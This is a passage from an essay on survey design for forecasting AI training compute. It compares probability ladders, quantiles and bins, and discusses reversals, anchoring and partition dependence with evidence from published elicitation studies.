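Adding rungs makes reversals more common, even for a forecaster whose underlying belief is perfectly coherent. Suppose the forecaster's true probabilities fall in equal steps from 100% at the bottom rung to 0% at the top. The forecaster answers each rung separately, perhaps on different days, and each answer has its own random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. (For simplicity, the model lets answers go slightly above 100% or below 0%.)

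With n rungs there are n − 1 neighbouring pairs, and the true gap in each is g = 100/(n − 1) points. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.1 points. A pair reverses when that difference outweighs the true gap, so

expected reversals = (n − 1) × Φ(−g / 5√2).

| Rungs | True gap (points) | Chance that a given pair reverses | Expected reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
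| 5 | 25 | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| 11 | 10 | 7.9% | 0.8 |
| 21 | 5 | 24% | 4.8 |

Going from 11 rungs to 21 doubles the number of pairs but multiplies the expected number of reversals by six, because each pair is three times as likely to reverse. About 59% of the 11-rung ladders would contain at least one reversal, as would nearly all of the 21-rung ladders. If the designer kept adding rungs, each pair's chance of reversing would approach 50%, because the true gap would become negligible compared with the errors.

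These reversals are small, averaging about 4 points on the 21-rung ladder, which is too little to affect most uses of the curve. Analysts usually remove them with isotonic regression, which finds the closest monotone set of answers. A study that reports only how many ladders contained a reversal will make long ladders look worse than they are.

On real ladders, the gaps between neighbouring true answers vary. In the running example, where the largest run by the end of 2028 is centred on 10^28.5 FLOP, the true answers at 10^27 and 10^27.5 are 99.9% and 97.7%. They are only about 2 points apart, so an error of 5 points would often reverse their order. The same model gives 0.03 expected reversals for the four whole-order rungs from 10^27 to 10^30, 0.8 for seven half-order rungs and 2.5 for thirteen quarter-order rungs. With seven rungs, over 90% of the expected reversals come from the lowest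 and highest pairs. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because a forecaster who is nearly certain is unlikely to misstate the probability by 5 points.

A reversal between separate answers can also occur without random error. A forecaster may answer the 10^28 rung in January and the 10^28.5 rung in June, and reasonably give the higher rung a higher probability because a company has announced a huge data centre in between. On a public site, different people may answer different rungs. If one forecaster would give two neighbouring rungs 50% and 30%, and another would give them 80% and 60%, both are coherent. But if the first answers only the lower rung and the second only the higher one, the site will show 50% followed by 60%.

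### Answering on one screen

The independence assumption fails when a forecaster sees all the rungs together. Someone who feels optimistic about compute that day will answer too high on every rung, and an error shared by two neighbouring answers doesn't change the gap between them. If the errors on any two rungs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 7.1 points to 2.2, and the expected number of reversals on the 21-rung ladder falls from 4.8 to about 0.25. Most forecasters would also notice and fix the remaining reversals.

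Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean better answers. When respondents answer in increasing order of threshold, as in the Survey of Economic Expectations, the first answer limits all the later ones, which is why Gouret concentrates on it. Suppose the forecaster in the running example carelessly answers 70% at 10^27 instead of 99.9%. To avoid a reversal, they must then give 70% or less at 10^28, where they believe 84.1%. If they answered each rung separately, the mistake would show up as a reversal. On one screen, they may lower their later answers to fit the first, which would hide the mistake. A researcher who wants to measure how noisy forecasters are should therefore ask about the rungs separately and in random order, while someone who only needs a usable curve can put them all on one page.

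By contrast, rounding every answer to the nearest 5% can't create a reversal, because the larger of two numbers never rounds to a lower value than the smaller one does. It can create ties. On the thirteen quarter-order rungs, the bottom three answers all become 100% and the top three all become 0%, so four of the twelve neighbouring pairs are tied. With twenty-five rungs, ten of the twenty-four pairs are tied. Taken literally, a tie means the record has no chance of landing between the two rungs, which the forecaster doesn't believe.

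Uneven rounding can reverse the order of two answers. A forecaster who believes the probabilities for two adjacent rungs are 84% and 82% might round the first to 80% and report the second exactly. People often switch between coarse and fine rounding near 0% and 100%, where the probabilities on a compute ladder are closest together.

### Reversals in household surveys

The best available measurement comes from questions about the stock market. In an online appendix to *Heterogeneity in households’ stock market beliefs*, von Gaudecker and Wogrolly (2020) analyse surveys that RAND's American Life Panel carried out between 2008 and 2016. Panel members gave probabilities for the return on the Dow Jones share index over the next 12 months, at thresholds of −20%, zero and +20%. They got no reminder that their answers had to be in order.

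Of the sets of answers from 3,030 panel members, 15% contained a reversal, 28% contained a tie but no reversal, and 57% were strictly in order. The two neighbouring pairs had similar reversal rates, at 8% and 7%. Part of the problem may be the wording, since the questions about a 20% fall and a 20% rise ran in opposite directions. This makes a conflict harder to spot than on a ladder where every question has the form "above this threshold".

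Random errors of 5 points can't explain these rates. On average, panel members gave a 75% chance of a return above −20%, 44% for one above zero and 27% for one above 20%. For someone whose true beliefs matched those averages, 5-point errors would reverse one of the pairs less than 1% of the time. Either the respondents made much larger errors, or many of them believed the three probabilities were much closer together or, in some cases, had no definite belief at all. Averages can be monotone, as these are, even when individual answers aren't.

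The reversals also distorted the results. Compared with the historical record, the panel seemed slightly too optimistic about the chance of a gain above 20%. When von Gaudecker and Wogrolly excluded people with reversals, the remaining members were too pessimistic about this chance, as they were at the other two thresholds.

People who understood probability better broke the rule less often. In a regression covering 805 panel members, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of probability numeracy gave tied or reversed answers about 6 percentage points less often. General financial knowledge and rough knowledge of the market's performance over the past year had similar associations. Rounding to multiples of 10 had no such association with any of these measures. Because the regression combines ties with reversals, it can't show how much numeracy reduces reversals alone.

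No published study seems to have counted reversals on a compute ladder. The stock-market figure is a poor substitute, and it could be too high or too low. Experienced forecasters are more numerate than the average household, which should lower the rate, but a compute ladder would usually have more than three rungs, which should raise it if people answer the rungs separately. Asking for quantiles instead of probabilities doesn't remove the problem, since Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* that some people put quantiles in the wrong order too.

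### The Coherence Forecasting Scale

If people who follow the rules of probability also make better forecasts, a coherence test could help to choose whom to ask about compute. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed such a test, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. The questionnaire tests how well people understand and apply several rules of probability, including monotonicity, complementarity and stochastic dominance. Complementarity requires the chances that an event will and won't happen to add up to 100%. Stochastic dominance concerns when one uncertain prospect is at least as good as another at every level.

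Ho and colleagues gave the questionnaire to people in three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy. In all three, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts. Questionnaire scores also explained differences in accuracy better than any other psychological or demographic measure the researchers collected.

In an earlier poster, Ho and Budescu (2020) used a version of the scale with five parts, which covered events with two outcomes, events with three outcomes, time horizons, distances in space and probability intervals. When people took it again a week later, the correlation between their two scores was between 0.66 and 0.76, so the scale measures something fairly stable, with a good deal of noise. Among 243 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between coherence and average squared error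 was −0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

The scale also helps in choosing a group of forecasters. In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, Ho combined forecasts from two samples, one from Amazon Mechanical Turk and one from Good Judgment Open. Keeping only the most coherent people gave more accurate combined forecasts than any other method based on individual test scores. A purely statistical method was even more accurate, but such methods were generally less stable as the size of the crowd changed.

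None of this shows that putting a reversed compute ladder in order would make it more accurate, or that people with monotone ladders are better at forecasting compute. Monotonicity is only one of the rules the scale covers, and the published results are for the whole scale. A high score may also reflect numeracy or a willingness to take care over a dull questionnaire, and either could improve forecasts even if coherence itself does not.

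### Orderly answers and considered beliefs

How much a monotone ladder reveals about the forecaster depends on how the designer asked the questions. If a forecaster answers five rungs separately, in shuffled order and without seeing the earlier answers, a monotone result is strong evidence that they had some stable picture in mind, because five different probabilities given at random would be in the right order only once in 120 attempts. If all five rungs appear on a single screen, a monotone result is almost no evidence of this, because anyone can type 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 down the page without thinking about compute.

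Ties make the test even easier to pass, since answering 50% at every rung counts as monotone. The American Life Panel asked people who gave a 50% chance of the market falling what they meant, and 47% of the time they said they were unsure. Their other two answers were also 50% about half the time when they were unsure, compared with about a third of the time when they meant that a rise and a fall were equally likely. Identical answers are therefore a warning sign that a person is unsure, though some people with a real opinion also give them.

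Gouret provides the clearest evidence that people can give monotone answers without holding a real belief behind them. Interviewers in the stock-fund survey pointed out any answer that was out of order, yet many first answers still contradicted the range the respondent had just given. The respondent with a range of $600 to $1,100, for example, could have answered 50%, 40%, 30% and 10% at the four thresholds. Those answers are monotone, but the first contradicts the stated minimum.

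Gouret's test is lenient. It allows up to a 10% chance that the investment will end below the stated minimum, and it classifies a first answer as uninformative only if the answer is 50% or on the wrong side of 50% when the stated range implies near certainty. Even so, at least 30% of the answers that failed were numbers other than 50%, mostly multiples of 5 or 10, so discarding only the 50s would leave them in the data.

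Small reversals are weak evidence against a forecaster. Under the error model, a careful forecaster with a coherent belief would produce about five on a 21-rung ladder answered one rung at a time. But a reversal of 30 points almost certainly means that the forecaster misread a question or changed their mind. If two rungs had the same true probability, independent errors of 5 points would put the higher rung that far above the lower one only about once in 90,000 tries.

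The same kind of check would work for compute. The designer can ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before showing the ladder, then include a rung just outside that range. A forecaster who gives 10^27.5 FLOP as the lowest plausible record should be nearly certain that the record will pass 10^27. Repeating a middle rung after some unrelated questions would also show how much the answers vary between attempts.

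## Asking for probabilities, quantiles or bins

A ladder is an example of the fixed-value format, in which the designer supplies thresholds and the forecaster supplies probabilities. In the fixed-probability format, the designer supplies probabilities, such as 5%, 50% and 95%, and the forecaster supplies the corresponding values, which are quantiles. In the bin format, the designer splits all possible outcomes into ranges that don't overlap, and the forecaster divides 100% among them. People give noticeably different distributions depending on the format, even though all three formats describe the same curve, and researchers disagree about which is best.

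### The same belief in three formats

For the largest training run completed by the end of 2028, a fixed-value question could be "What is the probability that the run will use more than 10^28 FLOP?" A fixed-probability question could be "There is a 25% chance that the run will use ____ FLOP or less." A bin question would list ranges from "10^27.5 or less" to "more than 10^29.5", with a reminder that the answers must total 100%. The forecaster in the running example, whose distribution is centred on 10^28.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, would answer as follows.

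| Format | Designer supplies | Forecaster answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 10^27.5, 10^28, 10^28.5, 10^29, 10^29.5 | 97.7%, 84.1%, 50%, 15.9%, 2.3% |
| Fixed probabilities | 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% | 10^27.68, 10^28.16, 10^28.5, 10^28.84, 10^29.32 |
| Bins | Six ranges, divided at the same five thresholds | 2.3%, 13.6%, 34.1%, 34.1%, 13.6%, 2.3% |

All of these answers come from one cumulative distribution, so they convert into each other. The top three bins add up to 50%, which is the probability of exceeding 10^28.5. The 25% quantile is 10^28.16, so a forecaster asked for the probability of exceeding that value would have to answer 75%. If the forecaster gives any other answer, the difference comes from how the question was asked.

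An analyst can still create a difference between the formats afterwards by interpolating, because the known points are in different places. Joining the five quantiles with straight lines puts the 10% quantile at 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and joining the five rungs the same way puts it at 6.1 × 10^27. The true value is 7.2 × 10^27. A fair comparison of formats has to allow for the effect of interpolation.

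Quantiles have one clear advantage in principle, because the designer doesn't need to guess where the forecaster's distribution lies. For example, the confident forecaster whose answers on whole-order rungs were all 100% or 0% would give 5% and 95% quantiles of 10^28.25 and 10^28.75, which show how narrow the distribution is. Quantiles would also show that the forecaster who sees a one-in-five chance of an investment collapse doesn't have a lognormal distribution, even though their four ladder answers looked almost perfectly lognormal. This forecaster's 5% quantile is 1.39 orders of magnitude below the median and the 95% quantile is only 0.65 above it, whereas a lognormal would have equal gaps.

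### Reporting a known distribution

Nobody can see a forecaster's belief directly, so it is hard to tell whether a format has captured it. In 2014, Goldstein and Rothschild addressed this by controlling the information on which people based their beliefs. They showed 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked what another 100 numbers from the same source would look like. Some people drew the answer as a histogram by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others answered direct questions, including one group that gave seven quantiles. To avoid technical language, the researchers asked this group to imagine the 100 balls lined up in order and give the value of, for example, the 11th ball from the left.

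The histograms were much more accurate. Quantiles read off them were wrong by 0.94 units on average, compared with 2.09 for the quantiles people stated directly. Only about 40% of people put their stated quantiles in the right order, and even their answers had errors 26% larger than those from the histograms. Showing the same 100 numbers in a different order, which should make no difference, changed the stated quantiles by 1.2 units on average and the histograms by 0.4.

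Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, adapted this method and got a different ranking. They showed about 3,600 people the results of 100 imaginary local elections, which came from one of four distributions of vote share: wide or narrow, and symmetric or lopsided. Each person then answered in one of five formats:

- two fixed-value questions, which asked for the most likely result and the probabilities below 40% and above 60% (or below 45% and above 55%);
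- a quantile question, which asked for the median and the 25% and 75% quantiles;
- "bins and balls", a histogram like Goldstein and Rothschild's;
- a hybrid from the economist Charles Manski, in which people chose their own lowest, highest and most likely values and then gave probabilities for the two bounds.

The researchers fitted a curve to the answers in each format and measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. A divergence of zero means a perfect match. The last column of the table is the sum of the divergences for the four distributions. The other columns give the standard deviations of the fitted curves, in percentage points of vote share.

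| Format | Wide, symmetric | Wide, lopsided | Narrow, symmetric | Narrow, lopsided | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 6.4 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Manski hybrid | 9.7 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 0.28 |
| Quantiles | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.65 |
| Bins and balls | 9.4 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 0.91 |
| Fixed values, 40% and 60% | 11.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 7.1 | 1.31 |
| Fixed values, 45% and 55% | 11.8 | 15.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 | 1.48 |

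People who gave quantiles implied a standard deviation of just over 5 points whether the elections they had seen were widely spread or not. Their total divergence is fairly low because 5 points happened to be close to the truth in all four cases. People who used the hybrid or the histograms made their distributions too wide, but they did give wider distributions when the true spread was wider. A planner mostly wants to know the width of a compute forecast, so I would worry more about quantiles than their second place suggests.

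Fixed values did poorly in large part because of where the two thresholds fell. In the narrow, lopsided case, the true distribution was centred on 67%, with about 99% of results above 55% and nearly all above 45%. Thresholds of 45% and 55% could reveal almost nothing about its shape, and the divergence was 0.52. With thresholds of 40% and 60%, about 9% of the distribution fell below the upper one, and the divergence dropped to 0.11. In the narrow, symmetric case, the 45% and 55% thresholds were better placed and did better. The experiment tested only pairs of thresholds, some of them badly placed, and a set of five or more could do much better.

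Differences in design also help explain why quantiles did so much worse for Goldstein and Rothschild. Their ten columns matched the ten possible numbers exactly, so people who drew a histogram only had to reproduce the frequencies they had seen. Leemann and colleagues asked for three quantiles instead of seven, then showed people their answers and asked whether a result was equally likely to fall in each of the four ranges. People who said no could correct their answers. Without this check, the divergence for quantiles in the wide, lopsided case was 0.98 instead of 0.47.

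In a similar experiment on health decisions, fixed values and quantiles represented participants' uncertainty about equally well (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*). Participants learned about treatments from simulated data and then described their uncertainty in either format. There was some preference for fixed values in the form of "chips and bins", a histogram that people build from counters. The researchers advise decision makers to choose either format and use it consistently, but suggest that fixed values may suit experts who are new to elicitation or can't get training in person.

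All of these experiments test how well people report a pattern they have just watched. A compute forecaster has never seen 100 draws of the 2028 record and has to construct the distribution by reasoning about chips, budgets and trends. A format that helps people recall frequencies may not help them construct a distribution this way.

### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster's 5% and 95% quantiles enclose a 90% interval, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reported in 1982 that such intervals often contained the true answer half the time or less. If a forecaster's 90% intervals for compute contained the outcome only half the time, and the stated and calibrated distributions were both normal on the logarithmic scale, the forecaster's standard deviation would need to be about 2.4 times as large. In the running example, the 90% interval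 would grow from 10^27.7–10^29.3 to about 10^26.5–10^30.5. The new lower end is below the compute Astra has apparently already used, so any missing uncertainty must be mostly on the upper side.

It is less clear whether quantiles cause this overconfidence. Klayman and colleagues found in 1999 that people were overconfident by about 5 percentage points when they gave probabilities, and by about 45 points when they gave 90% intervals. But the two figures measure overconfidence differently. Researchers judge a probability by how often events assigned that probability happen, and an interval by how often it contains the answer.

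In *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, Budescu and Du (2007) found no difference in miscalibration between stated probabilities and price intervals. They showed 63 graduate accounting students a year of prices for each of 40 real but unnamed stocks. The students gave the probability that each stock would be above $20 three months later, as well as a median and 50%, 70% and 90% intervals for its price. To compare the formats, the researchers calculated the probability of being above $20 that each set of intervals implied, and scored it in the same way as the stated probability.

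The students' 50% intervals were too wide, their 70% intervals were about right and their 90% intervals were too narrow. This matters for compute because a cautious planner would use the 5% and 95% quantiles.

Histograms seem to reduce the problem. In Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment, the 80% intervals taken from histograms contained 82% of the true distribution on average, while those from stated quantiles contained only 48%. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* cites several other studies as evidence that chips and bins improve accuracy and counter overconfidence. In its version, each expert has 20 chips worth 5% each, which is too coarse for the tails of a compute forecast. The forecaster in the running example wants to put 2.3% in each outer bin but would have to choose between 0% and 5%.

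### How bins widen a forecast

Wider answers are better only if people were too confident. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, asked the same American households about inflation in two ways in November 2020. One question had ten bins, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. The other let people name their own low, medium and high inflation rates and divide 100 points among them, so the question fixed neither the values nor the probabilities.

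The average standard deviation was 4.0 percentage points when people were given bins and 1.4 when they chose their own scenarios. About 30% of people put some probability in every bin, including the one for deflation of more than 12%, which the United States last experienced in 1921. Few people mentioned deflation when they chose their own values. Boctor and colleagues suggest that some people feel they ought to give an outcome some probability just because it is on the list. Eyting and Schmidt also found that predefined intervals anchor people's answers.

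Inflation over the following year was 6.9%. The average forecast was 2.5% from the bins and 4.1% from the scenarios, so the scenarios came closer. But for a household with the average answers, 6.9% was two standard deviations above the scenario forecast and only 1.1 above the bin forecast. A researcher scoring the central estimate would prefer the scenarios, while one checking how often 90% intervals contained the outcome might prefer the bins.

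Format had an even larger effect when Leemann and colleagues asked 500 people about Donald Trump's share of the popular vote in the 2020 election. The standard deviation was 5.4 points with the Manski hybrid, 7.5 with quantiles, 13.1 with bins and balls, and 16 to 18 with fixed values. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so differences in what people believed are very unlikely to explain the threefold range. Leemann and colleagues considered the widest distributions implausible because vote shares vary so little in American presidential elections.

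### Quantiles in the wrong order

Fixed values did better than fixed probabilities in Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. Participants made a series of choices between two bets rather than typing in numbers. One bet was on an uncertain quantity, and the other was on a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size sets the chance of winning. For compute, one choice might be between winning if the 2028 record is 10^28 FLOP or less and winning if the wheel stops on the coloured sector. In the fixed-value version, the threshold stays at 10^28 and the size of the sector changes until the person has no preference between the bets. In the fixed-probability version, the sector stays the same and the threshold changes.

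Fixed values had a slight but consistent advantage in monotonicity, accuracy and precision. They were also slightly faster, and most participants preferred them. This is some evidence against using quantiles, but a typical compute questionnaire has no wheel, and people who type their answers may make different mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues saw some of those mistakes. One of their questions asked for the value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the quantile version, people filled in values for 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Some gave values that fell as the percentages rose. Others gave values that rose and then fell like the outline of a bell curve, perhaps because they thought they were supposed to draw the distribution. In the bin version, people divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". Any non-negative answers that add up to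 100% form a valid distribution, so bins prevent reversals, but they also leave researchers unable to detect this kind of confusion.

### Telling good forecasters from bad ones

Despite these errors, Zhu and colleagues favour quantiles because they judge a format by how reliably it identifies the best forecasters. Their 1,147 participants took five forecasting surveys, whose questions came in sets of six. In the first survey, each person answered one set as quantiles and another as bins, and in the fifth survey they answered the same two sets with the formats swapped. If accuracy reflects a lasting skill, people who do well in the first survey should also do well in the last.

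| Measure | Quantiles | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Share of variation in that accuracy predicted by the three surveys in between | 66% | 17% |
| Internal consistency of the six-question sets, first survey | 0.54–0.71 | 0.06–0.50 |

Internal consistency measures how closely the questions in a set agree about who is accurate, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. By this measure, a researcher could learn more from six quantile questions than from six bin questions.

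Part of the difference comes from the scores. Zhu and colleagues graded bins with a relative of the ranked probability score, which ignores where an outcome falls within a bin. Quantile scores use the exact distance. The standard one charges a forecaster who gives q as the p quantile, when the outcome is x,

p × (x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − p) × (q − x) if x is below q.

Honest answers minimise the expected penalty. Raising q slightly increases the penalty by (1 − p) per unit if the outcome is below q, which has probability F(q), and reduces it by p per unit if the outcome is above q. The expected increase and reduction balance when (1 − p)F(q) = p(1 − F(q)), which simplifies to F(q) = p.

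In the running example, the ladder score is the same whether the outcome is 10^28.05 or 10^28.45. But the total penalty for the five quantiles, measured in exponents, is 0.59 at 10^28.05 and 0.28 at 10^28.45. Many such differences help separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated forecasters of known skill. When the outcome was close to what everyone expected, the forecasters' bin scores were similar. When the outcome was a surprise, the only forecasters with perfect scores were poor ones who had put extreme probabilities on the right bin by luck. More bins would presumably spread the scores out, so the five-bin result may understate how well a larger number of bins would do.

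Scores can be reliable even when forecasts are inaccurate. Someone who enters quantiles in reverse order in every survey will score badly each time, which raises the correlation between surveys. Some of the 0.58 correlation could therefore reflect who understood the question rather than who forecast well. A designer could test this by removing people with disordered quantiles and recalculating the correlation.

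### Dates for human-level AI

The closest evidence within AI forecasting comes from surveys about dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that used two versions of each timing question. In the fixed-years version, researchers gave the probability that a milestone would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the year by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The wording affected the answers to every prediction question.

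The effect also appeared in later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that timelines in a 2019 survey were 57% shorter with fixed probabilities than with fixed years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and the 2016 survey averaged the two.

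One possible reason is that people asked when the chance will reach 90% infer that it will get there, while people asked for the probability by each year can keep it low throughout. If so, the effect should be smaller for questions about the size of the record training run in a fixed year, because there will certainly be a record. It could still appear in questions about the date of the first run above 10^29 FLOP.

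A twofold difference in forecast timing would be very large for compute. If Astra used 9 × 10^26 FLOP, reaching 10^29 in three years would require compute to grow about fivefold a year, in line with the recent trend. Reaching it in half that time would require about 23-fold growth a year. Few informed forecasters would accept both growth rates, so the well-known trend should limit how far the question format can move their answers. Forecasters of human-level AI have no comparable trend to anchor their answers.

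### Choosing a format for compute

These studies reached different conclusions partly because they used different criteria. Abbas and colleagues looked at order, accuracy and speed, Leemann and colleagues at the match with a known distribution, and Zhu and colleagues at the ranking of people. The participants also differed. Confusion about quantiles is a serious drawback of the format in a general online sample, but much less of one among experienced forecasters who have used it before.

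Zhu and colleagues' result is the most relevant to finding the best compute forecasters from a few questions, and it favours quantiles. The evidence on eliciting the distribution itself is weaker, because no experiment here used a quantity whose plausible values differ by a factor of a thousand. Vote shares can't go outside 0–100%, and the numbers in Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment ran from 1 to 10.

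That range strengthens the case for quantiles, because a designer who puts the bins or rungs in the wrong place loses most of the information. But it also makes slips more serious. A forecaster who types 10^28 instead of 10^29 moves a quantile by an order of magnitude, while a slip on a ladder affects only one probability. Compute measured in FLOP also has a very long upper tail, much like the lopsided distributions that caused trouble for quantiles in the election experiment. On a logarithmic scale, the distribution may be close to symmetric, which could make quantiles easier to judge.

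The format can also matter when an analyst combines several people's forecasts, because *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution than averaging probabilities.

A designer with time for a few more questions can use one format to check another. Suppose the forecaster in the running example gives a median of 10^28.5 and a 95% quantile of 10^29.32. Later, the designer asks for the chance that the record will exceed 10^29.32. The consistent answer is 5%. If the forecaster says 20%, a normal curve through the median and this new point has a standard deviation of 0.97 orders of magnitude, almost twice the original 0.5. The designer can then show the forecaster both answers and ask which is closer to what they believe.

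## How rung placement, units and wording move the answers

Two designers can choose the same format and still get different forecasts of the largest training run. Forecasters' answers depend on the values they see, such as whether the ladder starts at 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. They also depend on how the designer divides the range, whether the question asks for a probability or a date, and which units and definitions it uses. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

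### Anchoring on the values shown

People who are unsure of a number tend to start from any number in front of them and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Eyting and Schmidt tested whether thresholds act as anchors. They showed 45 people a screen with 225 dots and asked how likely the number of dots was to fall in each of four ranges. One group saw thresholds of 150, 200 and 250, and another saw 200, 250 and 300. Two more groups saw thresholds only 25 dots apart, centred on either 200 or 250.

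Raising the thresholds by 50 dots raised the average estimate by about 40, from 205 to 244. Each average was within six dots of the corresponding middle threshold and about 20 dots from the true number. Because there were so few participants, the size of the shift is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 54 dots.

Halving the width of the ranges also cut the average standard deviation from about 14 dots to 4, but part of that drop probably comes from the calculation, in which Eyting and Schmidt placed each range's probability at its midpoint. If someone's belief were normal, with a mean of 205 dots and a standard deviation of 30, and they answered every version consistently, this method would give a standard deviation of 33 dots for the wide ranges and 26 for the narrow ones. For the same person, raising the wide thresholds by 50 would move the calculated mean by less than 2 dots,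 so the 40-dot shift must come from the answers.

Some of that shift may have been sensible, since a person who can't count the dots in time might guess that the experimenter put the thresholds around the right answer. Compute forecasters might make the same guess about the rungs of a ladder. If they shifted by the same 80%, raising every rung by half an order of magnitude would move the median in the running example from 10^28.5 to 10^28.9 FLOP, 2.5 times as much compute. Informed forecasters should shift less, because they know the current record and the recent growth rate.

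Eyting and Schmidt instead ask for several point predictions, without mentioning thresholds, percentages or quantiles. People give one estimate for a case where the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low, one for equal penalties, and one for the reverse. These work like the quantile penalties described earlier, so the best answers are the person's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

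The payment scheme gives each person an endowment of points and deducts some for every unit of error. The remaining points set their chance of winning a fixed prize. Using points this way stops cautious people from spreading their predictions too widely, as they would if the points were money. But if the endowment is too small, a large error uses up the whole endowment and people have no reason to avoid still larger ones, so they place their predictions too close together. In simulations, an endowment as large as the width of the central 50% interval was enough to prevent this.

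In the main experiment, 282 students forecast five quantities, including the sum of ten dice and a past temperature in Frankfurt. They gave either point predictions or probabilities for fixed ranges, then received a weak or strong hint and answered again. Before the hints, the two methods were about equally accurate on every task except counting dots, where the fixed ranges did better. Strong hints improved the point predictions more than the range probabilities. After a strong hint, students who gave point predictions made bets that matched their stated beliefs 5% to 20% more often. Students giving point predictions were also 25% faster on their first forecast, though they had to give three numbers instead of four.

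This pattern suggests that thresholds help people who know less than the designer and hinder people who know more. A designer asking experts about compute can therefore collect a few estimates before showing any rungs. However, the three predictions leave the shape of the tails beyond the 25% and 75% quantiles unknown, and one prediction could still anchor the next.

If the project needs a ladder, the designer can measure anchoring by giving half the panel rungs from 10^27 to 10^30 and the other half rungs from 10^28 to 10^31. Without anchoring, the two halves should give similar answers at the rungs they share. Finding enough forecasters is hard. If answers at 10^29 have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, each half needs about 63 people to reliably detect a 10-point difference between the halves.

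### Spreading probability over the ranges offered

People also tend to divide probability too evenly among whatever possibilities the question lists. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose someone who knows nothing about next week's weather is asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day. They may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 50% for each. If asked which day will be hottest, they may think of seven and start from 14% for each.

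Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested such pairs of questions in 2003. When the wording drew attention to all n possibilities, 49% of people answered exactly one in n, compared with 19% under the yes-or-no wording. The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. After reading part of a job candidate's recommendation letter, people gave the candidate a median 40% chance of success under the yes-or-no wording and 23% under the other wording. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. Most of the effects on stated probabilities reappeared but were weaker. One of the original questions and a study of bets gave no consistent support for the effect.

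Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the same bias for continuous quantities, which makes it relevant to training compute, also a continuous quantity. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities for the listed outcomes and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

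*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted combination of a person's real support for an outcome and a prior belief. In a simple version with n ranges, the prior belief gives each range an equal share:

stated probability of a range = (1 − w) × believed probability + w / n.

Here w is the weight on the even spread. Nobody knows its value for compute forecasters, so the 25% used here is only an illustration. The forecaster in the running example believes there is an 84.1% chance that the record at the end of 2028 will be above 10^28 FLOP. Each version of the question below has the same two ranges at or below 10^28, divided at 10^27.5, but splits the region above 10^28 differently.

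| Ranges above 10^28 | Stated chance above 10^28 | Stated chance above 10^29.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4% | Not asked |
| 4, divided at 10^28.5, 10^29 and 10^29.5 | 79.8% | 5.9% |
| 7, also divided at 10^30, 10^30.5 and 10^31 | 82.5% | 12.8% |
| Actual belief | 84.1% | 2.3% |

Splitting the region above 10^28 from one range into seven raises its total probability by 11 points, although the forecaster's belief hasn't changed. Here the split happens to bring the total closer to the belief, but for a pessimist who believes the chance is 20%, it would raise the stated figure from 23% to 34%, further from the belief. The distortion is largest in the upper tail. With seven ranges, the stated chance of passing 10^29.5 is more than five times what the forecaster believes, because four of the nine ranges on the screen lie above that value. Partition dependence could also help explain why 30% of the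 American households that Boctor and colleagues surveyed put some probability in every inflation bin.

A ladder can also bias the answers, because each rung is a yes-or-no question and a forecaster who thinks about the rungs separately may start from 50% each time. With the same 25% weight on 50%, the answer at 10^29.5 would be 14.2% instead of 2.3%, and no answer could fall below 12.5%. But adding rungs wouldn't change the existing answers, as long as the forecaster still thought about each rung separately.

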